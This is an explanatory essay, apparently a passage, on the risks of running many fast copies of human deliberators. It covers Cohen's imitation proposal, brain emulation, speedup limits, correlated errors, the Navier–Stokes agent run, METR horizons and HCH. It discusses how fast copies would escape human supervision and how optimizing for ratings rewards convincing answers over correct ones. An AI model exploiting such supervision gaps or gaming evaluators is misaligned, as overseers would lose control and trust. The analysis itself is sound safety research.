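# Risks from simulating many human deliberators far faster than real time

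## What it means to simulate human deliberators, and why people have proposed it

Simulating a human deliberator means running a computer program that works through a question, or at least answers it, as a human would. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing great harm, have proposed running many such programs at high speed, instead of an AI that reasons in its own way. In one of the plainest versions, *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), Michael Cohen asked whether very many copies of programs that imitate ordinary people using a computer, running much faster than a person thinks, could keep anyone from building dangerous AI.

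### Cohen's proposal

The procedure records a group of people in a house as they respond at a keyboard to images, videos and sound files shown by a computer. Each response counts as an action, and whatever reaches the household between actions counts as an observation. A learning algorithm uses this record to infer the household's policy, which gives the probability of each possible next action after any given history. The idealised version assumes unlimited computing power and a set of candidate policies that includes the true one, whereas a real system would need approximations throughout. After T rounds of recording, the algorithm picks the most probable candidate given the record, and the operators freeze that policy. The frozen policy runs quickly because the computer no longer has to track the other candidates. Cohen claimed that, for large enough T, it seemed safe to run.

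Cohen had in mind using the copies for a "singleton", a single decision-making body at the top of the world order, or for global coordination with some kind of preventive policing. In the discussion under the post, Cohen listed tasks the copies might do: monitoring computers and individuals, writing code, hacking, phishing, making money, managing other copies and reporting to their bosses. The people in the house would take turns at the keyboard so that a copy would always feel rested. At one point Cohen assumed seven billion copies, an order-of-magnitude figure that allows one monitor for each living person. Living people would still have to convince every serious AI lab that any attempt to run a superhuman AI is unconscionably dangerous.

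A copy at work will sooner or later meet inputs that the household never saw. For this Cohen sketched a second version, in which learning never stops, under the recursive name HSIFAUH ("Humans Stepping In For An Uncertain HSIFAUH"). Before each action the program estimates how much it would learn from watching the humans choose. If the expected gain is above a threshold ε, the humans choose and the program updates. If it is below, the program acts in their place, drawing on a blend of all the candidate policies, each weighted by its current probability. The threshold gives a guarantee of sorts. The expected gain is the weighted average of how far each candidate lies from the blend, and since the true policy is one of the candidates, its own term cannot exceed the total:

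w(true) × KL(true ‖ blend) ≤ expected gain < ε

w(true) is the probability that the program currently assigns to the true policy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. Dividing by w(true) shows that the program's error when it acts alone is below ε / w(true). This bound is tight only once the program assigns substantial probability to the true policy.

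The arrangement reduces speed, because a copy that defers has to wait for a living person. Another participant objected that the humans who step in cannot have read everything a much faster copy has read. Cohen partly agreed, removed "learning new skills from a textbook" from the list of tasks, and suggested that the other tasks might still be possible if the humans reviewed only the last hundred or so actions and observations.

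### Three things that go by the name of copying a person

Cohen's copies are programs that learn from a record of behaviour. Other writers use "copying people" to mean modelling the brain, or a chatbot told to play someone. These techniques copy different things and are at very different stages of development.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a brain emulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs by implementing the same internal dynamics, and calls a model that matches them by other means a simulation. It says an emulation must at least include nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of the synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to each other) and some account of the different cell types, and must operate at the timescale on which neurons fire. Nobody has come near this for a human brain. The largest piece of human brain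 mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Complete maps exist for a worm with about 300 neurons and for the fruit fly, with about 140,000. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, estimates that full emulations of the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish are three to eight years away, and that one of the human brain is a few decades away.

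Even a complete map of a brain's connections leaves a good deal out. A new fruit-fly map released in 2026 records how many connections run from one neuron to another, but not their exact strength or delay. After its release, people posted videos of a virtual fly brain playing the video game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the code behind several such demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The Beat Saber fly's maker had overtrained it on a single track, and it made little use of its visual input.

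Learning is even harder to emulate. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* says that most emulation work holds the synapses fixed, so a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form a memory. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for how synapses change would probably still be coherent. The memo compares it to the original person after long exposure to a drug, recognisable but with altered learning, emotions and personality. The scan would also destroy the brain, so a team that collected the wrong information could not scan it again.

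A human imitator, the kind of program Cohen wanted, copies a person's behaviour at a keyboard, and the person's thoughts matter only as far as they affect that behaviour. Partial versions exist. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) describes a way of training computer-using agents on screen-recorded tutorials from the internet. The videos have no log of clicks and keystrokes, so a separate model detects when each action took place and infers what it was. The result is a sequence of observations and actions much like Cohen's household record. Companies have begun to collect such records directly. In April 2026 Meta was installing software on its US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots for AI training, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Meta will start tracking employees screens and keystrokes to train AI*. By June it was pausing the programme over security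 concerns, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees*. Data like these can teach a program how people in general use a computer, but Cohen's plan needs a model of particular people that is good enough to act in their place.

It is unclear, even in theory, how much of a person such a model would contain. When a participant asked whether the copies would have childhood memories, Cohen answered that a good enough imitation would, and that "I suppose that would make them false memories". But if none of the recorded tasks involved conversation, a copy might not act much like a human when its childhood came up. Cohen thought that any conscious entity inside an accurate imitation would believe it was a real person as long as its inputs looked like the household's, and would become suspicious at the same point the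 household would have.

The third technique gives a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, a description of a person to imitate. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) reports the most careful attempt of this kind among those discussed here. The team recruited 1,052 people, representative of the US population, and interviewed each for two hours. To question a simulated person, they put the full interview transcript into the model's prompt with an instruction to imitate that individual. They then compared the model's answers with the real person's on a large social survey, a personality inventory, five economic games and five experiments. On the survey, the simulated people matched the real people's answers 85% as accurately as the real people matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if someone repeated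 80% of their own answers, a simulation at that level would match 68% of them.

This technique already works and costs little, but it is the least like the brain of the three. Max Schons, who led the brain emulation report, told the Allen Institute that language models are brain simulators "in a sense", since they replicate certain aspects of human behaviour without the brain's architecture.

### Fidelity, speedup, subjective time and optimization pressure

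The Stanford percentage is one measurement of fidelity, which is how closely a copy matches the person, including in situations where nobody has compared the two. Someone who always orders correctly for their partner at their usual restaurant has high fidelity there, but that is weak evidence that they would order correctly in a foreign city, and hardly any evidence that they could predict the partner's vote on a jury.

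Speedup, written s, is the number of hours of human-equivalent thought that a copy does in one real hour. A speedup of s = 2 is like playing an audiobook at double speed, which gets through two hours of story in one real hour. Subjective time is time measured by the thinking done. A copy that runs for t real hours has s × t subjective hours, and N such copies have N × s × t in total.

Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects unlikely outcomes that score well on some goal. A tenant who takes the first flat on the list applies none. One who views 32 flats and takes the best gets an outcome that a random choice would produce one time in 32, which is five halvings of probability, or five bits. In general, selecting an outcome in the top fraction p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so picking the best of a million plans takes about twenty, even if ordinary minds produced all of them. The score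 can also leave out things that matter, so a tenant who ranks flats by rent alone may end up with one that is cheap because something is wrong with it.

### Superintelligence without a better mind

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide, describes three forms of superintelligence that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and adding members or organising them better can improve it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, just as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

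Bostrom describes an extreme version of the first. In a passage that Milan reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*, an emulation at ten thousand times human speed writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and one at a million times does a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. At s = 10,000, a four-hour afternoon gives about four and a half years of unbroken thought, enough for a thesis. But the 2026 memo estimates that one human emulation would occupy between 10,000 and 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips and would reach at most about five times human speed. The chips have to synchronise after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and at ten times human speed the computation alone would take longer than the time available between synchronisations. That particular limit doesn't apply to a learned imitator, which has no simulated neurons to update.

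Neither speed nor numbers require a mind better than a human one. A copy of a competent accountant run at s = 100 would take the same steps as the original, but finish a hundred hours of bookkeeping in one. A thousand copies could divide a multinational's accounts among them and finish an audit that no single accountant could finish in a career, even though no copy understands anything that the original did not. Quality superintelligence would require someone to build a different mind, which Cohen hoped to avoid. The three forms may not stay separate, since on Bostrom's account each could eventually lead to the others. Enough fast human-like researchers might work out how to build the better mind themselves.

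### The argument for safety and the worry about it

The safety argument starts with people whom others already trust with a task. A faithful copy of such a person would do what the person would have done. Running the copies faster produces the same decisions sooner, and running more copies produces more of them, but neither turns a good decision into a bad one. A faithful copy also has human values already, whereas anyone who builds an AI from scratch has to instill them. The people don't have to be perfect. If they would have reached a safe outcome given enough time, their copies should do no worse, and the copies have more time. HCH and amplification, two schemes already under discussion when Cohen wrote, apply the same idea to many short-lived copies that consult one another. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) defends the imitation of humans against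 published arguments that it could lead to extinction.

The worry is that what is true of one copy for one hour may not be true of a million copies over a thousand subjective years, which is a billion person-years of thought. Those thousand years would take less than nine hours at Bostrom's millionfold speedup and two centuries at the memo's fivefold limit. Suppose a trustworthy person has a one-in-a-million chance each year of making a disastrous choice. Colleagues would never detect that risk, but over a billion person-years we would expect a thousand such choices.

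Larger scale also changes the deliberators' circumstances, which adds to the concern about rare slips. One reply to Cohen's post argued that humans are reasonably benign while they have little power over others, and that the plan would record them in that condition and then extrapolate to a very different one. The memo extends this doubt to emulations, since even a perfect one might not stay trustworthy in the unusual circumstances it would encounter. Cohen responded to such questions by asking whether the real humans in the house try to take over the world when they step in to choose an action. If they were well-adjusted at the start, Cohen did not think that everyone would end up dead, however strange things became for them.

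## What speed adds and what numbers add

The billion person-years behind the worry about rare slips is a million copies thinking for a thousand years each. A thousand copies thinking for a million years each would give the same total. The split may not matter much for counting slips, but the total is a poor guide to what the copies could get done. A faster copy gets further along a single line of thought before a deadline. A larger group can follow more lines at once, though no member gets any further along its own.

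### Checking Bostrom's figures

A thousand years is about 8.8 million hours, so at a millionfold speedup an emulation could do a thousand years of thinking in 8.8 real hours. This fits Bostrom's "working day" if the emulation never sleeps. Human academics work perhaps 2,000 hours a year, so a millennium of ordinary academic work is about two million hours, which the emulation would finish in two. In the passage that Milan reproduces, an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed also reads a book in a few seconds. That is correct, since eight hours of reading would take it 2.9 seconds.

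Bostrom imagines a friend dropping a teacup, which the fast mind watches drift towards the carpet for several hours. That is too long, though his argument doesn't depend on it. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would seem like 75 minutes to a mind running ten thousand times faster. A fall that seemed to last three hours would have to start from nearly six metres up.

### What the hardware argument shows

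These calculations take the speedup as given. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, which accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, gives the best-known argument that hardware could deliver a speedup of 10,000. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. At one billion switches a second, the transistor is ten million times faster. The argument then allows a thousand sequential transistor operations for the work of each neural spike, which reduces the speedup to 10,000.

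The site's writers consider a thousand steps generous, because it would mean that a spike's strength had to be read a thousand times in a row, with each reading affecting the next. The figure covers only the information that a spike carries. They say it doesn't predict what a full simulation of a neuron would need, because it leaves out the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. Nobody knows how many steps in series that computation must take, but the writers would be surprised if it took well over a thousand, because biology tends to do things in parallel.

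Even if all of this is right, it only limits how fast a chain of steps could run on transistors. It doesn't show that anyone can build a brain's worth of transistors that stay synchronised at that speed. The chips in the 2026 memo's estimate have to synchronise after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. At s = 10,000 that interval lasts ten billionths of a second, in which light travels three metres, so chips that fill a hall cannot exchange signals quickly enough. The memo's fivefold limit applies to today's chips in a data centre, whereas the site's 10,000 is what transistors might allow in a far more compact machine. The speed of a learned imitator depends mainly on how fast a model can produce text or actions.

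### The part that stays slow

A fast mind still has to wait for deliveries and other slow events in the outside world. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, lists things that would hold back even very capable AI. Growing bacteria or other cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months, and studies of long-term effects in people can take decades. Scientists often have to run experiments in sequence, because each builds on the last. People take time to reply, and much existing software is slow. More thought does little to overcome some obstacles. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them.

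Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the cost of such delays. Suppose a project takes one unit of time at human speed, and a share p of that time is thinking that a copy can speed up. The thinking now takes p/s and the rest still takes 1 − p, so the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a drug project takes 1,000 days, of which 900 are spent thinking and 100 waiting for cultures and deliveries. If the thinking runs 1,000 times faster, it takes less than a day, and the project takes 100.9 days, making it about 9.9 times faster overall. Speeding up the thinking a million times instead would save less than one more day. Because 10% of the work still takes as long as before, the project can never become more than ten times faster.

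| Share of the work that speeds up | Gain at s = 10 | Gain at s = 100 | Gain at s = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

Speed therefore adds much more to some powers than to others. Of the jobs Cohen had in mind for the copies, writing code needs little besides a computer and probably belongs near the bottom of the table. Phishing is limited by how soon someone opens the email, and preventive policing by how long officers take to cross town.

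The ceiling can rise, because p can change. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around the slow parts over time, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals. Many biological discoveries also don't depend on one another, so researchers can pursue them at the same time. Amodei guesses that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of major discoveries in biology tenfold or more. A tenfold increase is still modest for a population of millions running at ten to a hundred times human speed, and it is about what the law gives when a tenth of the work stays slow.

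Amdahl's law limits how soon a project ends, but not how much a copy can think while it waits. At s = 1,000, a copy that waits one day for a result has 2.7 subjective years to work out what it would do after each possible outcome. The slowness of the outside world is therefore only partly reassuring to anyone worried about what the copies might plan.

There is now some evidence on how much AI speeds up a whole research process. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a speedup of about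 1.7 times due to AI. Amdahl's law would give that figure if AI agents had taken over about half of the work and did it five times as fast as people. This is only one possible explanation, since a company can also make faster progress by running more agents.

This small gain could grow. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

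### What an overseer would face

Human supervision does not speed up with the copies. At s = 1,000, a copy waits about a week of subjective time if its overseer takes ten minutes to answer a question. About 333 subjective days pass for the copy during the overseer's eight-hour workday, and another 1.8 years pass during the sixteen hours before the next one. Over a weekend, from five o'clock on Friday to nine on Monday, the copy has more than seven years without supervision.

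Waiting for answers can use up most of the speedup. Suppose a copy in the second version of Cohen's plan runs at s = 1,000 and defers to living people once per subjective hour, and they need one minute to choose. The hour of thought takes 3.6 seconds and the reply takes 60, so the effective speedup drops from 1,000 to about 57. Faster hardware could not raise it above 60. To keep half its original speed, the copy could consult people only about once every 17 subjective hours. Operators in a hurry will therefore have a reason to let the copies ask less often.

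### Work that divides and work that does not

Adding copies does not speed up a task that one copy must do from beginning to end. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet, which a person running at ten times normal speed would do ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would do it only a bit sooner than one. It suggests that a fast system can do at least as well as a comparable group at anything the group can do. Groups may still have an advantage because they combine different knowledge and approaches, though a single fast system could also try different approaches one after another.

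METR makes a similar distinction in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because they could be divided among a thousand people. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

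Serial depth, the longest chain of thoughts in which each step needs the result of the one before, makes this more exact. If a job contains W hours of thought in total and its longest chain takes D hours, then N copies at speedup s need at least

max(W/N, D) / s

real hours. Suppose an audit needs 10,000 hours of work, and its longest chain, from the first suspicious invoice to the final conclusion, takes 40 hours. With 250 copies the work takes at least 40 subjective hours, and with 10,000 copies it still takes at least 40. Raising the speedup to ten would bring it down to four real hours.

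Language models also have a serial limit. A model does a fixed number of steps in sequence for each fragment of text it produces, but it can reason for longer by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and reading them back. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found that the length of task models can complete without a chain of thought has doubled roughly every year, much more slowly than the length they can complete with one. Human overseers can also read the written steps, if they can keep up.

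The formula leaves out the effort of coordination. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and ten thousand form almost fifty million. Organisations therefore restrict who talks to whom. *Superintelligence 5* observes that organisations move more slowly than their own members. For example, a shop assistant can stop a thief at once, but the company may have spent months or years on the procedures that put the assistant there.

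The guide's readers also argued over whether more scientists produce more science. One of them counted significant advances from four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. On a rough guess, the number of scientists rose by about as much, so total output hardly changed. The reader blamed limited attention, since each researcher can read only so many papers. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. A graphene researcher said the first graphene experiments were fairly simple, though they earned a Nobel Prize, while a publishable experiment some years later required an elaborate stack of sheets and wires. This researcher also doubted that progress would stay the same if science shrank to its size in the 1700s.

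The reader did not post the data in the discussion, and the count depends on what a list-maker considers significant, so the count is weak evidence that extra researchers add nothing. Which explanation is right still matters for fast copies. Copies that read a thousand times faster could relieve a shortage of attention, but if the easy discoveries have already been made, the copies will have to make the harder ones.

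Copies have one large advantage over newly hired people, which is that each new copy can start with everything its predecessors knew. Bostrom (2009) pointed this out in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that came before the book. Training another heart surgeon takes many years, but someone who already had a good copy of a surgeon could start another in the time it takes to load a program.

### Why copies share their mistakes

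Copies don't have to be trained separately, but their shared training also makes them less useful as second opinions because they all have the same gaps. If a surveyor has never learned to recognise a certain kind of damp, every copy of that surveyor will miss it. Averaging their estimates of the repair bill evens out the errors they made in adding up the other items, but the average still leaves out the damp.

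Suppose each of n judges makes an estimate whose error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the sum of their errors contains n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of judges. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The variance of the judges' average error shrinks towards zero as σ²/n if their errors are independent, but never falls below ρσ² if the errors have correlation ρ. A group of n correlated judges is as accurate as 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) independent ones, which approaches 1/ρ as n grows. At ρ = 0.3, ten copies are equivalent to 2.7 independent judges, a hundred to 3.26, and an unlimited number to about 3.3. At ρ = 0.9, even an unlimited number is equivalent to barely more than one. The formula has the same form as Amdahl's law,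 with the shared part of the error in place of the fraction of the work that can't be sped up.

METR's tests give an idea of how similar one model's runs can be. METR typically runs an agent six times on each task. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been an independent coin toss, all six would have failed on only one task in 64. Assuming that half the runs on the mixed tasks succeeded, the correlation between two runs on the same task is about 0.67. Unrelated people's results would be somewhat correlated too, because some tasks are harder for everybody. But on the third of tasks where the agent always failed, there is little reason to expect that a seventh copy would have helped.

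Shared mistakes matter less when someone can check the answer. A thousand wrong proofs do no harm if a computer rejects them and accepts the correct one. No such test exists for whether a law is wise or a war is justified, and a body of deliberators at the top of the world order would have to settle questions like these.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The clearest public case of what large numbers of agents can add is a mathematical problem with a checkable solution. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that the equations can break down in this way when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

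OpenAI describes the procedure in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). After hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, it set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones and several other problems. It divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another, and asked some groups to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations never break down and others to prove that they can. Nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems, showed them that result, and switched them to a newer version of the model when one became available. It also used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with other groups. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and finished about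 88 hours after the first agents started. Translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics, took another 17 hours.

Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours produce 880,000 agent-hours of work. That is about 100 years of work around the clock, or 440 working years at 2,000 hours each. These figures are rough upper limits because some agents joined late. The smaller result took about 5,000 agent-hours, or two and a half working years.

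The run also shows how fast such models write. On Navier–Stokes, the agents produced about 130 billion tokens (fragments of text) over 880,000 agent-hours, or 41 tokens a second for each agent. At about three-quarters of a word per token, each agent wrote about 1,800 words a minute, more than ten times as fast as people usually talk. This roughly agrees with Amodei's estimate that AI systems can read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20, which is 10 to 100 times human speed. The advantage is smaller on whole tasks. METR found that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions.

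OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker OpenAI model. At the same price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, or about $7 per agent-hour.

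The agents sent 2.7 million messages during this work, about three an hour for each agent and one for every 48,000 tokens. They seem to have worked mostly separately, which suits a search through many possible approaches with a reliable check at the end. One person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 3,000 working years to read the output, so nobody could have supervised the work by reading everything.

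It is hard to say how much of the success came from the number of agents, because OpenAI did not report a comparison with fewer agents, the model improved during the run, and people decided which problem should get the extra agents and when to share ideas. The smaller result, which took only about 100 agents, suggests that the quality of the model mattered a lot.

OpenAI built these agents to solve problems. They are not faithful imitators of humans, and nobody tested whether they would answer as any particular person would. The run is evidence of what speed and numbers can do for a capable worker, but not of whether a trustworthy person would remain trustworthy when copied ten thousand times.

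### How long a task one agent can handle

If copies cannot make up for a lack of serial depth, it matters how long a task a single agent can complete. METR measures this as a "time horizon". It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has AI agents attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating their chance of success to the time the professionals took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Task length here is a measure of difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may well finish a two-hour task in much less than two hours.

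The agent built on GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR's original plot showed the horizons of the best models doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In May 2026, METR warned that the tasks it then had could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

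The trend in AI time horizons looks more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The GPT-5 agent's horizon could then be anywhere from about one hour to just over five. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

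Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with the horizons OpenAI and Google observed in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR warns that its human times are for someone new to the project, and that horizons probably vary enormously between fields.

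For simulated deliberators, the judgment tasks in METR's November tests matter more than the software tasks. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A society of copies with these weaknesses could write software for years of subjective time and still be poorly suited to settling moral questions.

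### A country of geniuses

Amodei's picture of powerful AI combines speed and numbers with better minds. A company would run millions of copies of a model on the computers that trained it, each copy taking in information and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and expected computing clusters to be large enough by about 2027. A January 2026 version had 50 million geniuses, Fortune (2026) reported, and Amodei thought such a country might be the most serious national security threat in a century. Even one million copies at ten times human speed would do ten million years of thinking in a real year. If there had been one million Navier–Stokes agents instead of ten thousand, and the problem had divided well enough among them, they would have used up their 880,000 agent-hours in under an hour.

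Each of Amodei's geniuses is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, so they are not imitations of people either. They would still be copies of one model, so the formula for correlated judgments applies to them. At ρ = 0.3, all 50 million would be equivalent to about 3.3 independent judges on any question where the country relied on their average opinion. Amodei suggests training some groups of copies further for particular tasks. This might lower the correlation, though all the copies would have started from the same model.

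## Building a strong reasoner from many short-lived copies

Averaging the opinions of identical copies soon stops helping, because the copies share their mistakes. Giving each copy a different piece of the question might help more. If the pieces are small enough, no copy has to think for long, and the group might still answer questions that would take one person years. Much of the work on this idea starts from a design called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH".

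### Hugh and the machine

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2018) defined HCH by describing a person, Hugh, who can ask a machine questions. The machine perfectly imitates how Hugh would answer each question if he had access to the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without limit.

Suppose a town asks Hugh whether to build a bridge. Hugh might ask the machine what the bridge would cost, how many people would use it and how it would affect the river. A separate copy of Hugh takes each question, and the copy estimating the cost may ask further copies about steel prices and wages. A reader of the post pointed out that HCH is a family of designs, because it depends on who the person is and how long each copy may think. HCH also requires each copy to be paused until its answers come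 back.

Christiano considered HCH the best precise definition then available of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he thought it had plenty of problems. HCH also avoids running any single mind for centuries of subjective time, since each copy runs only long enough to answer its own question.

### How the recursion ends

A perfect copy of Hugh should react to a question just as Hugh did, so if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, his copies will too, and none of them will do any work. Hugh therefore needs a sensible rule, such as answering easy questions and splitting the rest into smaller ones, so that the next copy faces a different question from the one he faced. If asked to prove a theorem, for example, Hugh might see that three intermediate results would be enough and ask for a proof of each.

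Copies can also pass down a list of the questions that led to theirs, so later copies can notice when the questions have become circular. A copy that makes no progress can report that. The method is wasteful because copies in different branches may prove the same result thousands of times.

A little notation makes the definition more exact. Let f be any machine that gives one answer to each question, and let Amp(f) be the machine that gives the answers Hugh would give while consulting f. HCH is then a machine for which

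f = Amp(f)

Such an f is a fixed point of Amp, which means that applying Amp to it changes nothing. If every chain of subquestions ends in questions that Hugh answers alone, there is only one fixed point, because the answers at the bottom don't depend on f. The answers at each higher level, up to the original question, depend only on the answers below them.

Chains of questions that loop can have several fixed points. Suppose Hugh answers "Is the bridge safe?" by asking the machine the same question and repeating its reply. Hugh's answer will match the machine's whether it is yes or no, so both are fixed points. One reader raised a more worrying possibility, an answer so persuasive that everyone who receives it passes it on as their own. Christiano agreed that the definition allows a class of solutions when the questions loop, and that ruling out a bad one would take extra work.

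### Versions that someone could build

Nobody has a perfect imitator, so Christiano also defined versions of HCH that use programs that could exist. For a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ, so the person's help comes from the imperfect predictor itself. Asking P to predict the ideal HCH instead would generally give better predictions, but it is harder to set up because developers can record a person consulting P but not one consulting a perfect imitator.

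Another version uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to produce whatever earns a high score. For a learning algorithm A, max-HCHᴬ is A's output when A maximizes the evaluation given by a person who has consulted max-HCHᴬ. In the bridge example, HCHᴾ would write the report Hugh would have written, and max-HCHᴬ would write the report Hugh would rate most highly. This puts optimization pressure on Hugh's judgment, because a report can earn a high rating by being right or by being convincing.

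Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, an earlier version of the same post, considers letting the ideal HCH assign the score instead. Christiano thought this much more likely to lead to good actions than max-HCHᴬ. But developers have no way to obtain HCH's scores, so they cannot train a program on them by conventional methods.

None of these versions can be more capable than the algorithm inside it. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCHᴬ could probably match its algorithm and that HCHᴾ probably could not. A more cautious Hugh also makes the system less capable, but more likely to reflect his interests.

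In basic HCH, a copy receives one question and returns one answer. "Strong HCH" lets copies exchange further messages, which can contain pointers to other messages or copies. A pointer works like a reference number. A copy that finds a weakness in the bridge's foundations can send a colleague the number of a 200-page survey, and the colleague can open only the relevant page or forward the number without reading anything. *Factored Cognition*, a list of projects by Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to divide up reasoning, includes Mosaic, a prototype app in which people repeatedly split questions and pass such pointers.

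### Training one model to replace the tree

A tree of copies soon becomes too large to run. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed to train a single model towards the same answers, by a method they called iterated amplification. It has four parts:

1. A person, H, receives a question and thinks of a first subquestion, which the current model, X, answers. After a fixed number of subquestions, H answers the original question. H and the copies of X together make up Amplify(H, X).
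2. A second model, H′, learns from records of these sessions which subquestions H asks and how H combines the answers.
3. H′ takes the person's place and works with X through far more questions than a person would have time for.
4. X learns to give the resulting answers directly, without asking any subquestions. This is distillation.

All four run in parallel throughout training. At first X answers at random, so Amplify(H, X) is no better than H alone, and X learns only the answers H can give unaided. Once X can handle simple questions, H can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which X then learns to answer too.

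Suppose H asks two subquestions each time and X learns perfectly. After one round, X can do the work of one person. In the next round, H works with two copies of that model, so X learns to do the work of three people, then seven, then fifteen in later rounds. After n rounds, X does the work of 2ⁿ − 1 people, which is more than a billion when n = 30. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) calls the version in which the model simply imitates the group "imitative amplification". This version would reach HCH itself only with unlimited data, model capacity and training time.

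Christiano and colleagues expected that the finished model might solve a task in a completely different way from the person, perhaps by treating the problem as a whole rather than as a tree of subquestions. This could make the model much more efficient, but inspecting the subquestions may then not reveal how it reaches its answers.

### The 2018 tests

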